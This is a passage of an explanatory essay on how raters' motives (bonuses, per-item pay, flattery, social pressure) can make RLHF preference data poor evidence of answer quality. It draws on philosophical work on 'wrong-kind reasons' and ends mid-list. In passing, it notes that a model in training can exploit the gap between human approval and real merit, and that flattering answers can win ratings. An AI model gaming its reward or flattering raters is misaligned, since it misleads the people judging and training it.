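# Approval for the wrong reasons: the wrong-kind-of-reasons problem in human feedback data

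## Human ratings and the reasons behind them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of what the systems produce. A rater, who may be a paid worker or an ordinary user, compares two answers to the same request and picks the one she finds better. Developers collect many such choices and adjust the system to produce more answers like the ones raters chose. The method assumes that these choices have something to do with quality, but people sometimes choose an answer for reasons that have no bearing on how good it is. Philosophers use the term "reason of the wrong kind" for a consideration that favours approving of something without showing that it deserves approval. They encountered this problem in the theory of value well before RLHF existed, and it also arises in human ratings.

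Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, shows two real answers to a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote one and ChatGPT the other, in February 2025. Poem A is in neat rhyming couplets and ends with an ocean growing in the goldfish's heart. Poem B has a looser beat and uses the old joke about a goldfish's three-second memory, so that every lap of the bowl feels new. Developers ask people to judge answers like these because there is no answer key.

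Suppose a rater picks A. Perhaps the rhymes pleased her, or the last line did. But other things could also lie behind the choice:

- She earns a few cents per comparison, and A was on the side of the screen where her cursor already sat.
- Her agency pays a bonus to raters whose choices match the majority, and she guesses that most people like a rhyme.
- A opened by telling her what a lovely idea for a poem she had had. (Neither of the real poems did this.)
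- Her team leader is fond of rhyming verse and has told everyone so.
- She is using the chatbot for fun, and marking down a cheerful little poem felt rude.

All of these reasons lead to the same click. A rater who picks an answer because she believes a false statement in it is different, since she is trying to judge the answer's quality but makes a mistake. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) surveys this difficulty at length, and it would remain even if every rater had good motives.

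### How ratings train a model

In the first of RLHF's three steps, developers collect comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) established this approach with Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, taking three to five seconds over an average pair. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, a general-purpose language model. About 40 hired contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

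Companies also collect ratings from their users. ChatGPT has shown people two answers side by side and asked them to pick one, and other products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much of this feedback is used in training. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as of 2026 no developer of an open model has released its human preference data (the collected ratings) in full along with the methods used to collect it. The mix of human and AI-generated ratings behind the latest models is not public either.

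In the second step, developers train a reward model on the preference data. This is a separate model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the answer's score. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and σ turns the gap between them into a probability. Equal scores give each poem an even chance. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being the rater's choice. As Lambert points out, only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts who will win.

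Training uses the formula to infer scores from choices. Developers adjust the reward model until the choices in the data become as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). When A's score is one point higher, the loss is 0.31 if a rater chooses A and 1.31 if the rater chooses B, so each vote for B narrows the gap more than a vote for A widens it. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the two effects balance at a gap of about 1.

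Christiano and colleagues describe the score as "a latent factor explaining the human's judgments". They allowed for bad ratings by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which means even a much worse clip wins one time in twenty. Random answers favour neither side, so with enough data they do little harm to the ranking. A bonus for agreeing with the majority, however, can push many raters the same way. If the two poems are equally good and the bonus leads 73 raters in 100 to pick the one that rhymes, the fitted gap is again about 1, as if the rhyming poem were better. An influence like this is a shared bias, and collecting more ratings under the same conditions does not remove it.

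The third step trains the language model. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, to limit how much the language model exploited flaws in the reward model. Raters preferred the outputs of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They preferred the outputs of the full-sized version to GPT-3's about 85% of the time.

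Those headline figures are themselves ratings. The team also hired a second group of raters who had supplied no training data, and they favoured the new models at about the same rate, so the models had not simply learned the first group's quirks. But the second group came from the same vendors and did the same sort of paid work, so the check could not reveal a motive that both groups shared. The gains on narrower questions are more reassuring. On tasks where the source text fixed what an answer could say, the new models made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3, a drop that would be hard to attribute to the raters' motives.

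### Approval and what deserves it

To explain what goes wrong when a rater clicks for the bonus, we need an account of what makes a click right. The fitting-attitude account of value provides one, on which to be good is to be a fitting object of approval. In McHugh and Way's version, in *Fittingness First*, for something to be good is for it to be fitting to value it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, an attitude is fitting when its object merits it, so admiration fits the admirable and amusement fits the funny. The number of people who approve of something therefore doesn't settle whether it is good, just as many people may laugh at a joke that isn't funny.

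The idea that being good is being worthy of approval goes back at least to Franz Brentano in 1889, and A. C. Ewing gave it its classic form in 1947, defining "good" as "fitting object of a pro attitude". Part of its appeal is that it requires no further explanation of why we should approve of good things.

Brentano also applied the account to comparisons. He thought that to call one thing better than another is to say that it is correct to prefer it. The account therefore suits RLHF, where raters state preferences between pairs. On his view, a rater told to choose the better poem is being asked to choose the one that it is fitting to prefer. An output's merit consists of the features that make it fitting to approve of, given what raters are supposed to judge.

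A problem arises when philosophers define "fitting" as "supported by reasons". Roger Crisp imagined an evil demon who will inflict severe pain on you unless you prefer a saucer of mud. The threat gives you an excellent reason to prefer the mud, but the mud is still worthless. In *The Strike of the Demon*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2004) changed the story so that the demon demands admiration for himself. The threat gives you a strong reason to admire him but makes him no more admirable. If being admirable just meant that there were reasons to admire him, the threat would make him admirable. They called this the Wrong Kind of Reasons problem.

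The wrong-kind-of-reasons problem also arises without demons. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, who had identified it a few years earlier, gave the example of a rich, generous and touchy friend who will cut back his gifts if he suspects you of envy. You have a good reason not to envy him, but his possessions are as enviable as ever. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen note that a promised reward would create the same problem as a threat, and such a reward is close to a rating bonus.

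A right-kind reason for approving of something bears on whether it deserves approval, while a wrong-kind reason favours approving of it without bearing on that. Philosophers have long disputed how to draw this distinction without already relying on the notion of value, and Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen ended their own attempt doubtful that anyone could do it. Hardly anyone disputes, though, that the demon's threat is a wrong-kind reason.

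### From a rating to a claim about merit

Someone who trains a model on ratings, in the hope of getting good outputs, relies on a short inference:

1. The rating expresses the rater's approval of the output.
2. The rater approves of the output because of its merit.
3. So the rating is evidence of the output's merit.

Training can depend on this without anyone writing it down. Casper and colleagues trace RLHF to revealed preference theory in economics, which formalises the idea that we can learn people's goals from their behaviour. That idea is close to premise 1. Lambert contrasts it with the economist Amartya Sen's 1973 argument that choice and preference are different things. Premise 2 is a further step. Casper and colleagues observe that a reward model learns from human approval, not from a ground-truth measure of what is desirable, so a model in training can exploit any difference between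 the two.

Paying raters by the item undermines premise 1. A rater who clicks the nearest answer to reach the next item sooner has formed no view of either answer, so her rating expresses no approval. A wage alone does no harm, because if she earns the same whichever poem she picks, it gives her a reason to do the rating but no reason to pick A over B. A bonus for agreeing with the majority usually undermines premise 1 as well. A rater who likes B but picks A because she expects the majority to choose it reports an approval she does not have. She can do this without effort because the bonus depends only on her recorded choice, whereas the demon wanted real admiration.

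Flattery leaves premise 1 true but makes premise 2 false. A rater whom the answer has complimented may sincerely like it, and her click accurately reports her attitude. But she likes it because it made her feel clever, which doesn't make a poem about a goldfish any better. Even if she is honest, the inference from her rating to the poem's quality fails.

Social pressure can undermine either premise. A rater who picks A to avoid an argument with her team leader is hiding her view, so premise 1 fails. A rater who hears the team leader praise rhyming verse every day may come to like it, in which case premise 1 holds but premise 2 is in doubt. Money could also cast doubt on premise 2, if a rater talked herself into liking whatever earned her money.

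A rater who picks poem A to earn a bonus may still have picked the better poem, and without the bonus she might have picked it because it was better. But her choice is evidence of A's merit only to the extent that she would have been less likely to pick A if it were worse. If she would have picked A regardless, her choice is no evidence of its merit. In most real cases, the rater probably half likes the poem and half wants the money, so her choice is weaker evidence but still evidence. Ratings that depend in this way on something unrelated to merit are contaminated.

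Anyone who offers the trained model to the public as a better assistant, and not merely as one that 40 contractors tended to pick, has to infer merit from the ratings. A developer could avoid that inference by claiming only that training fits a model to what certain people chose, whatever their reasons. Ouyang and colleagues come near to this when they write that they aligned their model to the preferences of a particular set of raters, and that the instructions, the setting ("as a paid job") and the people who gave the instructions all influenced those preferences. That candid description relies on neither premise. But the same team also says that it wanted models that are helpful, honest and harmless, and it wrote detailed instructions so that raters would look for those qualities.

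### A problem about value and a problem about evidence

In the analysis of value, the problem is whether we can explain goodness in terms of reasons for approval without having to call the demon admirable. Solving it does not solve the problem for feedback, which is one of evidence, namely whether recorded choices show which outputs are good.

Even with a criterion that correctly sorted every reason into the right or the wrong kind, one would need to know the raters' reasons to apply it to preference data, and the data seldom include them. For each comparison, the database of Christiano and colleagues held the two clips and a record of which one the rater preferred, or that the rater found them equally good. Anthropic's early interface let raters mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale and add notes, but according to Lambert, the developers reduced each answer to a binary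 signal for training the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons judged by only one contractor because of cost, so there was usually no second opinion to compare with the first.

This difficulty is easy to miss in the philosophers' examples because they state the motive outright, so everyone knows about the demon's threat. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry remarks that cases like the demon's pose no real danger of confusion, and that philosophers have therefore come to treat the problem as a technical objection to one theory of value. A developer with a table of ratings is more like someone who learns only that 73 out of 100 people admire a demon, and has to work out from this what the demon is like.

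The second problem can also be addressed without solving the first. An agency can drop its bonus for agreement without holding any theory of value. Some philosophers, including Derek Parfit and Allan Gibbard, think that a threat like the demon's gives you no reason to admire him, only a reason to want to admire him. If they are right, the original puzzle is largely resolved, but the ratings of someone chasing a bonus are still as poor a guide to merit as before. The value of a rating as evidence depends on what motivated the rater. To learn this, a developer usually has to look beyond the ratings, at what the raters earned and who could see their choices, or run experiments that vary those conditions and see whether the choices change.

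## What makes a reason for approving the wrong kind

A developer who learns why a rater approved an output still has to decide whether the reason was of the right kind. A bribe clearly seems to be the wrong kind, but philosophers disagree about why, and their explanations give different results for less obvious motives.

Suppose a tenant pastes her lease into a chatbot and asks for a short summary. The answer is long and repetitive, and it leaves out the notice period. A rater who has read the lease notices these faults. Someone then offers the rater five dollars to actually approve of the answer, not just click a button, and, like the demon in the philosophers' examples, can tell whether she really finds it good. A satisfactory account should explain why the missing notice period bears on whether the answer deserves approval and the five dollars does not. Anyone who hopes to define goodness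 in terms of reasons also has to explain this without assuming that the answer is bad.

Derek Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, distinguishes two senses of "reason". Normative reasons are facts that count in favour of an attitude or an act, and motivating reasons are the considerations people act on. A man who jumps into a canal because he wrongly believes his hotel is on fire has a motivating reason to jump but no normative one. Disputes about the wrong kind of reason are mostly about normative reasons, but motivating reasons are the ones that damage a rating. The five-dollar offer does no harm to the data if the rater ignores it.

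### Facts about the answer and facts about approving of it

Parfit called a reason for a desire object-given if it comes from facts about the thing one wants, and state-given if it comes from facts about having the desire. Christian Piller drew much the same line in the same year, using the labels "content-related" and "attitude-related". Neither gave a precise definition, but many philosophers have since used the distinction to explain what makes a reason the wrong kind. For the rater, the argument goes like this:

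1. A right-kind reason for approving of an answer is a fact about the answer.
2. A wrong-kind reason is a fact about the benefits or costs of approving of it.
3. That approving would earn the rater five dollars is a fact about the benefits of approving.
4. So the five dollars is a wrong-kind reason.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen noticed that anyone can reword a fact about an attitude as a fact about its object. If approving of the summary would earn the rater five dollars, then the summary has the property that approving of it would earn her five dollars. That is a fact about the summary, so by step 1 the bribe is a right-kind reason. Ingmar Persson (2007), in *Primary and Secondary Reasons*, thinks that we can tell genuine object-given reasons from ones that are object-given only in name. Most readers will agree with him about the summary, but a definition cannot rely on that judgement,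 because it was supposed to explain it.

Mark Schroeder (2012), in *The Ubiquity of State-Given Reasons*, adds that a reason must concern the object in the right way. The intention to go to the beach and the belief that you will go plausibly have the same object, the proposition that you will go. Evidence that you will go, such as your having gone every Sunday for years, bears on that proposition, but it is a reason to believe that you will go, not to intend to.

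His main objection begins with four features, which he calls earmarks, that distinguish right-kind reasons from wrong-kind ones. He finds them by comparing two arguments for belief in God. Anselm offered what he took to be evidence that God exists, while Pascal offered a wager in which the believer stands to gain a great reward. People can believe much more easily for Anselm's kind of reason than for Pascal's. Evidence also makes a belief more rational as a belief and bears on whether it is correct. The fourth earmark is that wrong-kind reasons share a recognisable "flavour" across attitudes.

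The five dollars resembles Pascal's wager in all these respects. The rater cannot make herself find the summary good just because of the money. At best she could reread its clearest paragraph and try to forget the notice period. Even if that worked, her approval would be no more rational as an approval.

Schroeder then describes state-given reasons that have the features of the right kind. He is deciding whether to drive to Los Angeles tomorrow. The trip is worth the traffic only if his brother is there, which he doubts, and his brother will phone this afternoon to tell him. The coming call is a reason not to decide yet, though it is not a reason to drive or to stay at home. An intention formed now would close a question that he would do better to leave open. That is a drawback of having the intention, so the reason is state-given. Yet waiting for the call is easy and rational. He contrasts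 this with an offer of a thousand dollars for staying undecided, until half an hour before tomorrow's lecture, about whether to give it naked. He would find that very hard to do for the money, and as far as the intention itself goes, the only rational course is to intend to wear clothes.

Beliefs can work the same way. Suppose a doctor sends a suspicious spot of skin for a biopsy, and all the patient's earlier spots have turned out benign. The fact that the laboratory will soon report is not evidence about the spot, but it is a good reason for the patient not to conclude yet that the spot is harmless. Someone who accepted a thousand dollars to suspend judgement on a question where all the evidence was already in would find it much harder to do so.

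Schroeder thinks there are even state-given reasons of the right kind for having an intention. If his wife must know now whether she will have the car tomorrow, he has a reason to decide now to stay at home. She will manage with or without the car, so her need to know doesn't favour either plan. He suspects that nothing similar holds for belief, since people can always remain agnostic but cannot act without some intention.

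A rater may have such reasons too, for example when a colleague is checking the summary against the lease and will report in ten minutes. The coming report is a sensible reason to hold off approving, though it isn't evidence that the summary is good or bad. Someone who equates wrong-kind reasons with state-given ones would have to put it in the same class as a payment for abstaining. This theory correctly classifies the five dollars as a wrong-kind reason, but on grounds that would also apply to ordinary reasons for caution.

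A defender could restrict the theory to reasons for having an attitude, excluding reasons for lacking one. Schroeder replies that it would then no longer be a general account of the distinction. Pamela Hieronymi (2013), in *The Use of Reasons in Thought*, criticises his method instead. She argues that earmarks are only the symptoms with which an inquiry starts, and that a good account may lead us to reclassify some cases. Once we know what a duck is, we can deny that a quacking robot at Disneyland is one. This is a fair warning against relying on earmarks alone, but it does not defend the theory that Schroeder attacks, which Hieronymi also rejects, and it has force only for someone with a better account to offer.

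### Reasons that bear on a question

In *The Wrong Kind of Reason* (2005), Hieronymi traces the problem to the idea that a reason is whatever counts in favour of an attitude. Suppose you are wondering whether the butler did it. His desire for revenge counts in favour of believing him guilty. Hieronymi then imagines that a mob will kill you unless you give convincing testimony against him, and that you are a terrible liar. Believing him guilty is now the only way to save your life, which also counts in favour of believing it. We therefore need something else to tell the two reasons apart.

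Pamela Hieronymi proposes that a reason is a consideration that bears on a question. We form some attitudes by settling a question. For example, to conclude that the butler did it is to believe that he did it, and to decide to leave is to intend to leave. A right-kind reason for such an attitude bears on the question we settle in forming it. A wrong-kind reason bears only on whether the attitude would be good to have.

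If approval works like this, then in approving of the summary the rater would settle a question like whether it is a good summary. The missing notice period bears on that question. The five dollars bears instead on whether it would be good for her to approve, and she can answer yes to that without approving of anything. This would explain why the money cannot directly lead her to approve. Rewording the bribe as a fact about the summary makes no difference. It is true of the summary that approving of it pays five dollars, but knowing this does not help anyone work out whether the summary is good.

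The same fact can bear on whether a summary is good and on whether approving of it is worthwhile. If the rater's employer rewards careful judgement, the missing notice period shows both that the summary is poor and that approving of it would be bad for her. Hieronymi counts a reason as the wrong kind only when it bears solely on the value of having the attitude, so the missing notice period is still a right-kind reason.

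Her distinction is separate from the one between good and bad reasons. Someone who thinks that today will go well because he is a Capricorn has a bad reason of the right kind, since he thinks his star sign is relevant to how the day will go. If he notices that he would feel better for believing it, he has a fairly good reason of the wrong kind. A rater who approves of the summary because she thinks that longer summaries are more thorough also has a bad reason of the right kind. The five dollars is a good reason for wanting to approve, but it is of the wrong kind. Better instructions from the developer might correct the belief about length, but the rater who wants the money already knows what is wrong with the summary.

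Hieronymi acknowledges a gap in the account as a contribution to the theory of value. If approving of something means settling whether it is good, then defining "good" by appeal to right-kind reasons for approval is circular. Persson has a similar worry about desire, since wanting something seems to involve a commitment to its desirability. Hieronymi doubts that anyone can solve that problem. The circularity matters less to a developer, who mainly wants to know which question the rater settled.

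It is less clear that all approval consists in settling a question. Approving of a lease summary is plausibly reaching a conclusion about it, but a rater who finds a poem about a goldfish charming may not have concluded anything.

### Reasons that come with an activity

Schroeder (2008) argues in *Value and the Right Kind of Reason* that Hieronymi's account and its rivals are all too narrow, because the same problem arises wherever there is a correct way of doing something, such as tying a knot or setting the table for a state dinner at the White House. If an eccentric millionaire offered you thousands of dollars to leave one rope lying loosely across another, or terrorists threatened your family unless you put the salad forks beside the soup spoons, the correct way to tie a knot or set a table would not change. The accounts don't cover such cases, because tying a knot is neither a state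 of mind with an object nor something you do by answering a question.

Schroeder looks instead at who has each reason. The millionaire's offer gives you a reason that other people tying knots do not have. Moral reasons apply too widely. There may be a moral reason not to laugh at a cruel joke, but it applies to everyone, whatever they are doing, and makes the joke no less funny. He concludes that the right-kind reasons for an activity are those that necessarily everyone engaged in it has, just because they are engaged in it. "Necessarily" excludes the terrorists' threat even if they threaten the only person who ever sets that table. The correct way to do something is the way these shared reasons, taken together, favour.

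Shared reasons come from what anyone doing an activity must be trying to do. Anyone who is really tying a knot must be trying, at least a little, to make the ropes hold together, so everyone who ties knots has a reason not to just lay one rope across the other.

The account easily explains why the five dollars offered to the rater are the wrong kind of reason, since other people who approve of answers lack that reason. The reason would still be of the wrong kind if every rater in the agency, or everyone in the world, received the offer, because people could still approve of answers without it.

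Whether a reason is of the wrong kind depends on how one describes the activity. Schroeder says that activities are easy to come by, and that a move can be the wrong way to win a chess endgame and the right way to lose it on purpose. "Rating under a bonus scheme" is then an activity too, and everyone who engages in it necessarily has a reason to chase the bonus. Relative to that activity, the bonus seems to be a right-kind reason. To call it the wrong kind, a developer has to add that the raters should be judging answers.

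The account also has to supply reasons shared by everyone who approves of things. Schroeder tries two ways of doing this for admiration. First, admiring people tends to make us emulate them, so anyone who admires people has a reason to admire only those it would not be a bad idea to emulate. Second, admiration may represent people as having a certain feature. If there is a standing reason not to represent things falsely, anyone who admires people has a reason not to admire those who lack that feature.

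Sharadin, in *Schroeder on the Wrong Kind of Reasons Problem for Attitudes*, argues that neither attempt works. Someone can admire people who devote their lives to relieving hunger and disease without trying to emulate them, so admirers may not all share the reasons that come with emulating. The appeal to false representation gives only reasons against admiring people who lack the feature. For example, it explains why a person's lack of courage is a reason not to admire her, but not why her courage is a reason to admire her.

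Schroeder could add a standing reason to represent things truly. Sharadin answers that we would then have a reason to hold true beliefs about every number in the phone book. If a defender of Schroeder replies that this reason exists but is very weak, then the reason to admire a brave person would be very weak too. The added reason would also make irrelevant facts count in favor of admiration. To admire someone is perhaps to see her as a responsible agent, and her being an adult is some evidence that she is one, so her adulthood would count as a reason to admire her, even though being an adult is not admirable.

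In the rater's case, the appeal to false representation would explain why the missing notice period is a reason against approving, but not why a clear and complete summary deserves approval. Developers need both explanations, since a comparison records a winner as well as a loser. A useful test for ruling reasons out survives Sharadin's objection. If a consideration favours approving only because of a particular rater's circumstances, it probably has nothing to do with merit.

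### Whether the bribe is a reason to approve at all

Sceptics about wrong-kind reasons, such as Parfit and John Skorupski, would say that the five dollars, like the demon's threat, is only a reason to want to approve or to try to. McHugh and Way explain this view by comparing an incentive to admire someone with an incentive to have a headache. If someone pays you to have a headache, you have a reason to want one and perhaps to bring one on, but strictly speaking you have no reason for the headache itself.

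Persson bases the view on the idea of a direct response. We respond directly to a reason when we form an attitude because we see the reason as justifying it, as when we accept an argument's conclusion because of its premises. Someone who thinks nature shows signs of design can believe in God as a direct response to those signs, but the promise of eternal bliss in Pascal's wager can directly produce only a desire to believe. Persson therefore calls the wager a primary reason to want to believe in God and only a secondary reason to believe, meaning that it generally cannot produce the belief without help from evidence.

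By the same reasoning, the five dollars is a primary reason for the rater to want to approve of the summary. To satisfy that want, she has to look for primary reasons to approve. She may dwell on the accurate paragraph about the deposit and avoid thinking about the notice period. If she then approves, her approval will rest on real merits of the summary, but she will have noticed those merits rather than others because of the money. This influence would be hard to spot because she could give sincere and relevant reasons for her rating.

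Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, by contrast, think that a reason to want an attitude is also a reason to have it. Persson replies by changing the demon's threat. Suppose the demon will punish you unless, on Friday next week, you desire a saucer of mud. You now have a reason to want to have that desire on that Friday. It is hard to see how this could also be a reason to desire the mud now, since the demon does not care what you want today. Persson also points out that if a reason to want a desire were also a reason to have it, we should find it easy to acquire attitudes that benefit us, and we plainly do not.

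Persson's opponents ask why the value of an action should be a reason to act if the value of an attitude is no reason to have the attitude. He answers that we can usually do something just by wanting and trying to do it, so a reason to want to act is also a reason to act, whereas we can't adopt attitudes at will. His opponents also describe a courtier who has good cause to be angry with the queen and good cause to fear showing it. If the danger is no reason against the anger itself, the courtier seems stuck feeling angry and wishing in vain that he did not. Persson thinks that real courtiers manage by turning their attention away from whatever made them angry.

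Hieronymi raises a harder objection. If a reason is simply something that counts in favour, then the benefits of an attitude seem to be reasons for it. Considerations that show something good about believing count in favour of believing, just as considerations that show something good about attending a lecture count in favour of attending. The sceptic also cannot say that benefits are never proper reasons for states of mind. If an assumption would move an argument along, that is a good reason to suppose it, and being asked to imagine that there is no heaven is a reason to imagine it. So the sceptic must explain why benefits are reasons for supposing but not for believing or approving.

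Parfit's view does little to explain what makes a reason the wrong kind, because he thought that the notion of counting in favour could not be explained in other terms. Persson's view helps more, since he ties reasons to what a person could reason her way to. But he admits that we understand good reasoning much better for beliefs than for desires, because truth provides the standard for belief. Approval of a lease summary is perhaps close enough to belief that this difference doesn't matter.

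### Starting from fittingness

McHugh and Way explain reasons in terms of fittingness, rather than defining "fitting" in terms of reasons. They hold that an attitude sets a standard for its objects. The standard for belief is truth, and the standard for admiration includes humility and concern for others. The standard for approving of a summary would presumably include accuracy and completeness. Someone's willingness to pay for approval is not part of that standard, so a bribe does not make approval fitting.

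They then define a reason for an attitude as a premise of good reasoning from fitting attitudes to that attitude. The fact that the lights are on is a reason to believe that somebody is at home, because one can reason well from it to that belief. Roughly, reasoning is good if, other things being equal, it leads from fitting attitudes to a fitting attitude. They also require that the reasoner be able to reach the conclusion by being sensitive to the fact that the step preserves fittingness. This rules out reasoning from "grass is green" to "79 is prime". That step never leads from a fitting belief to an unfitting one, but only because it is always fitting to believe that 79 is prime.

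Suppose the rater believes that approving would earn her five dollars, and she wants the money. Her belief is true and her desire may be fitting, but approval of a bad summary is not fitting. Moving from that belief and desire to approval is therefore bad reasoning, and the five dollars is no reason to approve. McHugh and Way can agree with the sceptics about the bribe while giving an explanation that Parfit lacked. They can also allow that she reasons well if she starts from the same facts and forms an intention to get herself to approve.

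In *Reasons or Fittingness First?* (2017), Rach Cosker-Rowland argues that philosophers who start from fittingness have no advantage here over those who start from reasons, because the latter can distinguish the right kind of reason from the wrong kind by looking at additional consequences. If you leave the refrigerator open all day, an additional consequence is that the milk gets warm. The fact that you left it open is not an additional consequence, and neither is the truth that two and two make four, which would have held anyway. A wrong-kind reason for a favourable attitude depends on a fact about the additional consequences of having that attitude.

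The five dollars is clearly a consequence of approving. The test also applies to the reworded bribe, which treats the fact that approving of the summary pays as a property of the summary. That property would be no reason to approve if approving did not pay, so the reason still depends on the consequences of approving.

The test misclassifies some right-kind reasons, though. Suppose a modest woman would be embarrassed to learn that you admire her. Her embarrassment would be a consequence of your admiration, but it is also an admirable trait and so a right-kind reason to admire her. Cosker-Rowland therefore counts a reason as the wrong kind only if it depends on the consequences of this particular person having the attitude. The woman would be just as admirable if somebody else's admiration embarrassed her, whereas the rater would lose her reason to approve if the five dollars depended on somebody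 else's approval. To count a promise to approve as a wrong-kind reason, Cosker-Rowland has to treat keeping the promise as a noncausal consequence of approving, which is a little strained but gives the right result.

McHugh and Way complain that the sceptics cannot explain a principle they rely on, that something is a reason for an attitude only if one could form the attitude on the basis of it. Cosker-Rowland replies that McHugh and Way also need an unexplained principle, that the consequences of a favourable attitude never bear on whether it is fitting. McHugh and Way can say that the standards for such attitudes leave benefits out, but this only restates the principle as a fact about standards. If they can leave that fact unexplained, the sceptics can also leave their principle unexplained, as a fact about reasons.

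In correspondence with Cosker-Rowland, McHugh and Way answered that their principle merely generalises verdicts about cases that almost everyone accepts, while the sceptics' principle is a disputed piece of theory. Cosker-Rowland thinks either principle could be described either way, and notes that some people do feel that admiring the demon is in some sense fitting. If the criticism succeeds, it shows that neither approach has the advantage, not that McHugh and Way are wrong about the bribe. Their answer still has some force, because the claim that money does not improve a summary is more certain than any general claim about what people can base their attitudes on.

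### Where the accounts divide over ratings

On any of these accounts, the missing notice period counts against approving the summary, and the five dollars has no bearing on its merit. Offering five thousand dollars would not help, because the objection is to the kind of reason, not its strength. Schroeder, Hieronymi and Persson also agree that it is hard or impossible to approve directly for money. If so, bribes probably affect ratings mainly by leading raters to click without expressing approval and to search for merits in a biased way.

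The accounts disagree about cases where a rater relies on someone else's word. For example, a rater might approve of a different summary because a colleague who knows housing law tells her it is accurate. Ulrike Heuer (2018), in *The Relevance of the Wrong Kind of Reasons*, discusses similar cases, such as wanting a computer because it has had good reviews. The reviews are not what makes the computer good, so they are a reason of the wrong kind if right-kind reasons are the features that make a thing good, as a theory of value requires. Yet a sensible person can want the computer because of its reviews, and testimony is among the best examples of a right-kind reason for belief. Heuer concludes that philosophers have been using one name for two different problems.

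On Hieronymi's account, the colleague's word is a right-kind reason if the rater takes it to bear on whether the summary is good. It also passes Cosker-Rowland's test, because it does not depend on the consequences of approving. McHugh and Way doubt that a reliable friend's word that Jill is admirable is itself a reason to admire Jill, and they refine their account to deal with such cases. Hieronymi's classification is more useful to someone who wants evidence of merit, because the rating is informative if the colleague is reliable. However, ten raters who all rely on her add little to what she could have told the developer herself.

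The accounts divide again if the payer offers the five dollars for the click alone, whatever the rater's attitude. Real bonuses work this way. Hieronymi argues that there are no wrong-kind reasons for actions in her sense, because anything that counts in favour of doing something bears on whether to do it. Persson would also have to count the money as a primary reason for clicking, since the rater can click at will. Schroeder can still count it as the wrong kind of reason, because he can treat rating, like setting the table, as an activity with a standard of correctness that the money does not affect. He later conceded that such cases lack some of the earmarks of wrong-kind reasons, since it is easy to tie a rope badly for ten dollars and may be quite rational to do so.

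Hieronymi allows other objections to a reason for acting, for instance that a person's role excludes it. A rater who takes the money may have an excellent reason to click and still be failing at her job, depending on what the developer asked her to report.

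## Approving, rating, and what raters are asked to judge

A rater who marks the lease summary as the better of two answers has clicked a button, and she may also have found the summary good. The click is an action, while finding the summary good is an attitude. Five dollars is an ordinary reason for the click, but not for the attitude. Hieronymi notes in *The Wrong Kind of Reason* that someone who has decided to prepare dinner still has to prepare it. A rater who has concluded that the summary is good, however, already approves of it. The click is a separate step, which she can take whatever she has concluded.

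A rater who clicks for money is therefore not being irrational. Developers pay for clicks but want to know raters' attitudes, and they make a mistake when they treat a click as approval.

The word "preference" makes the gap easy to miss. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that it can mean a disposition to choose one option over another, a liking for that option, or an all-things-considered judgement in its favour. A bonus can quickly dispose a rater to choose poem A without making her like it more or judge it to be better, and "preference data" records only the choice.

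### Why money seldom produces approval directly

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagined a billionaire who offers you a million dollars to form an intention. He shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You will get the money tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will check your intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will arrive hours earlier, and you are free to change your mind.

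Earning the money is harder than it sounds. If you plan to take the million without drinking the toxin, you do not intend to drink it, and the same is true if you plan to form the intention now and change your mind after midnight. The contract forbids arrangements that would bind you to drink, such as hiring someone to kill you if you refuse, as well as hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the terms. In Kavka's telling, you end up gritting your teeth as midnight approaches and repeating to yourself that you will drink.

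Kavka's explanation is that intentions depend on reasons to act. The million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it. He thinks belief is similar, since we cannot believe whatever we want, only what our evidence allows.

Approval of the lease summary seems to work this way too, since it depends on how well the summary covers the lease and not on what the rater would earn by approving it.

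Kavka says that you cannot form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty, but his explanation applies most clearly when you have substantial reasons against the act. Hieronymi describes an easier case, in which someone with a reliable intention detector asks you to intend to drink a glass of water. You simply decide to drink it, and then you do. Whether a rater who is torn between the two goldfish poems could approve one for money just as easily depends on what approving is. If it means judging that A is the better poem, the money is irrelevant and she ought to remain undecided. If it is more like taking a side, a small payment might be enough.

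The other limit is practical. Real bonus schemes have no brain scanner, so a rater can collect the money without the attitude.

### Three ways a rating can mislead

Suppose a developer takes a click for poem A to show that the rater approves of A because of its merit. Leaving aside mistakes about the facts, this can go wrong in three ways:

- **False report.** The rater does not approve of A, or likes B better, but says otherwise.
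- **Shifted approval.** The rater does approve of A, but an incentive or a feeling has changed what she approves of.
- **Empty answer.** The rater has no view and answers anyway. Behavioural scientists have documented such answers for sixty years, according to Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.

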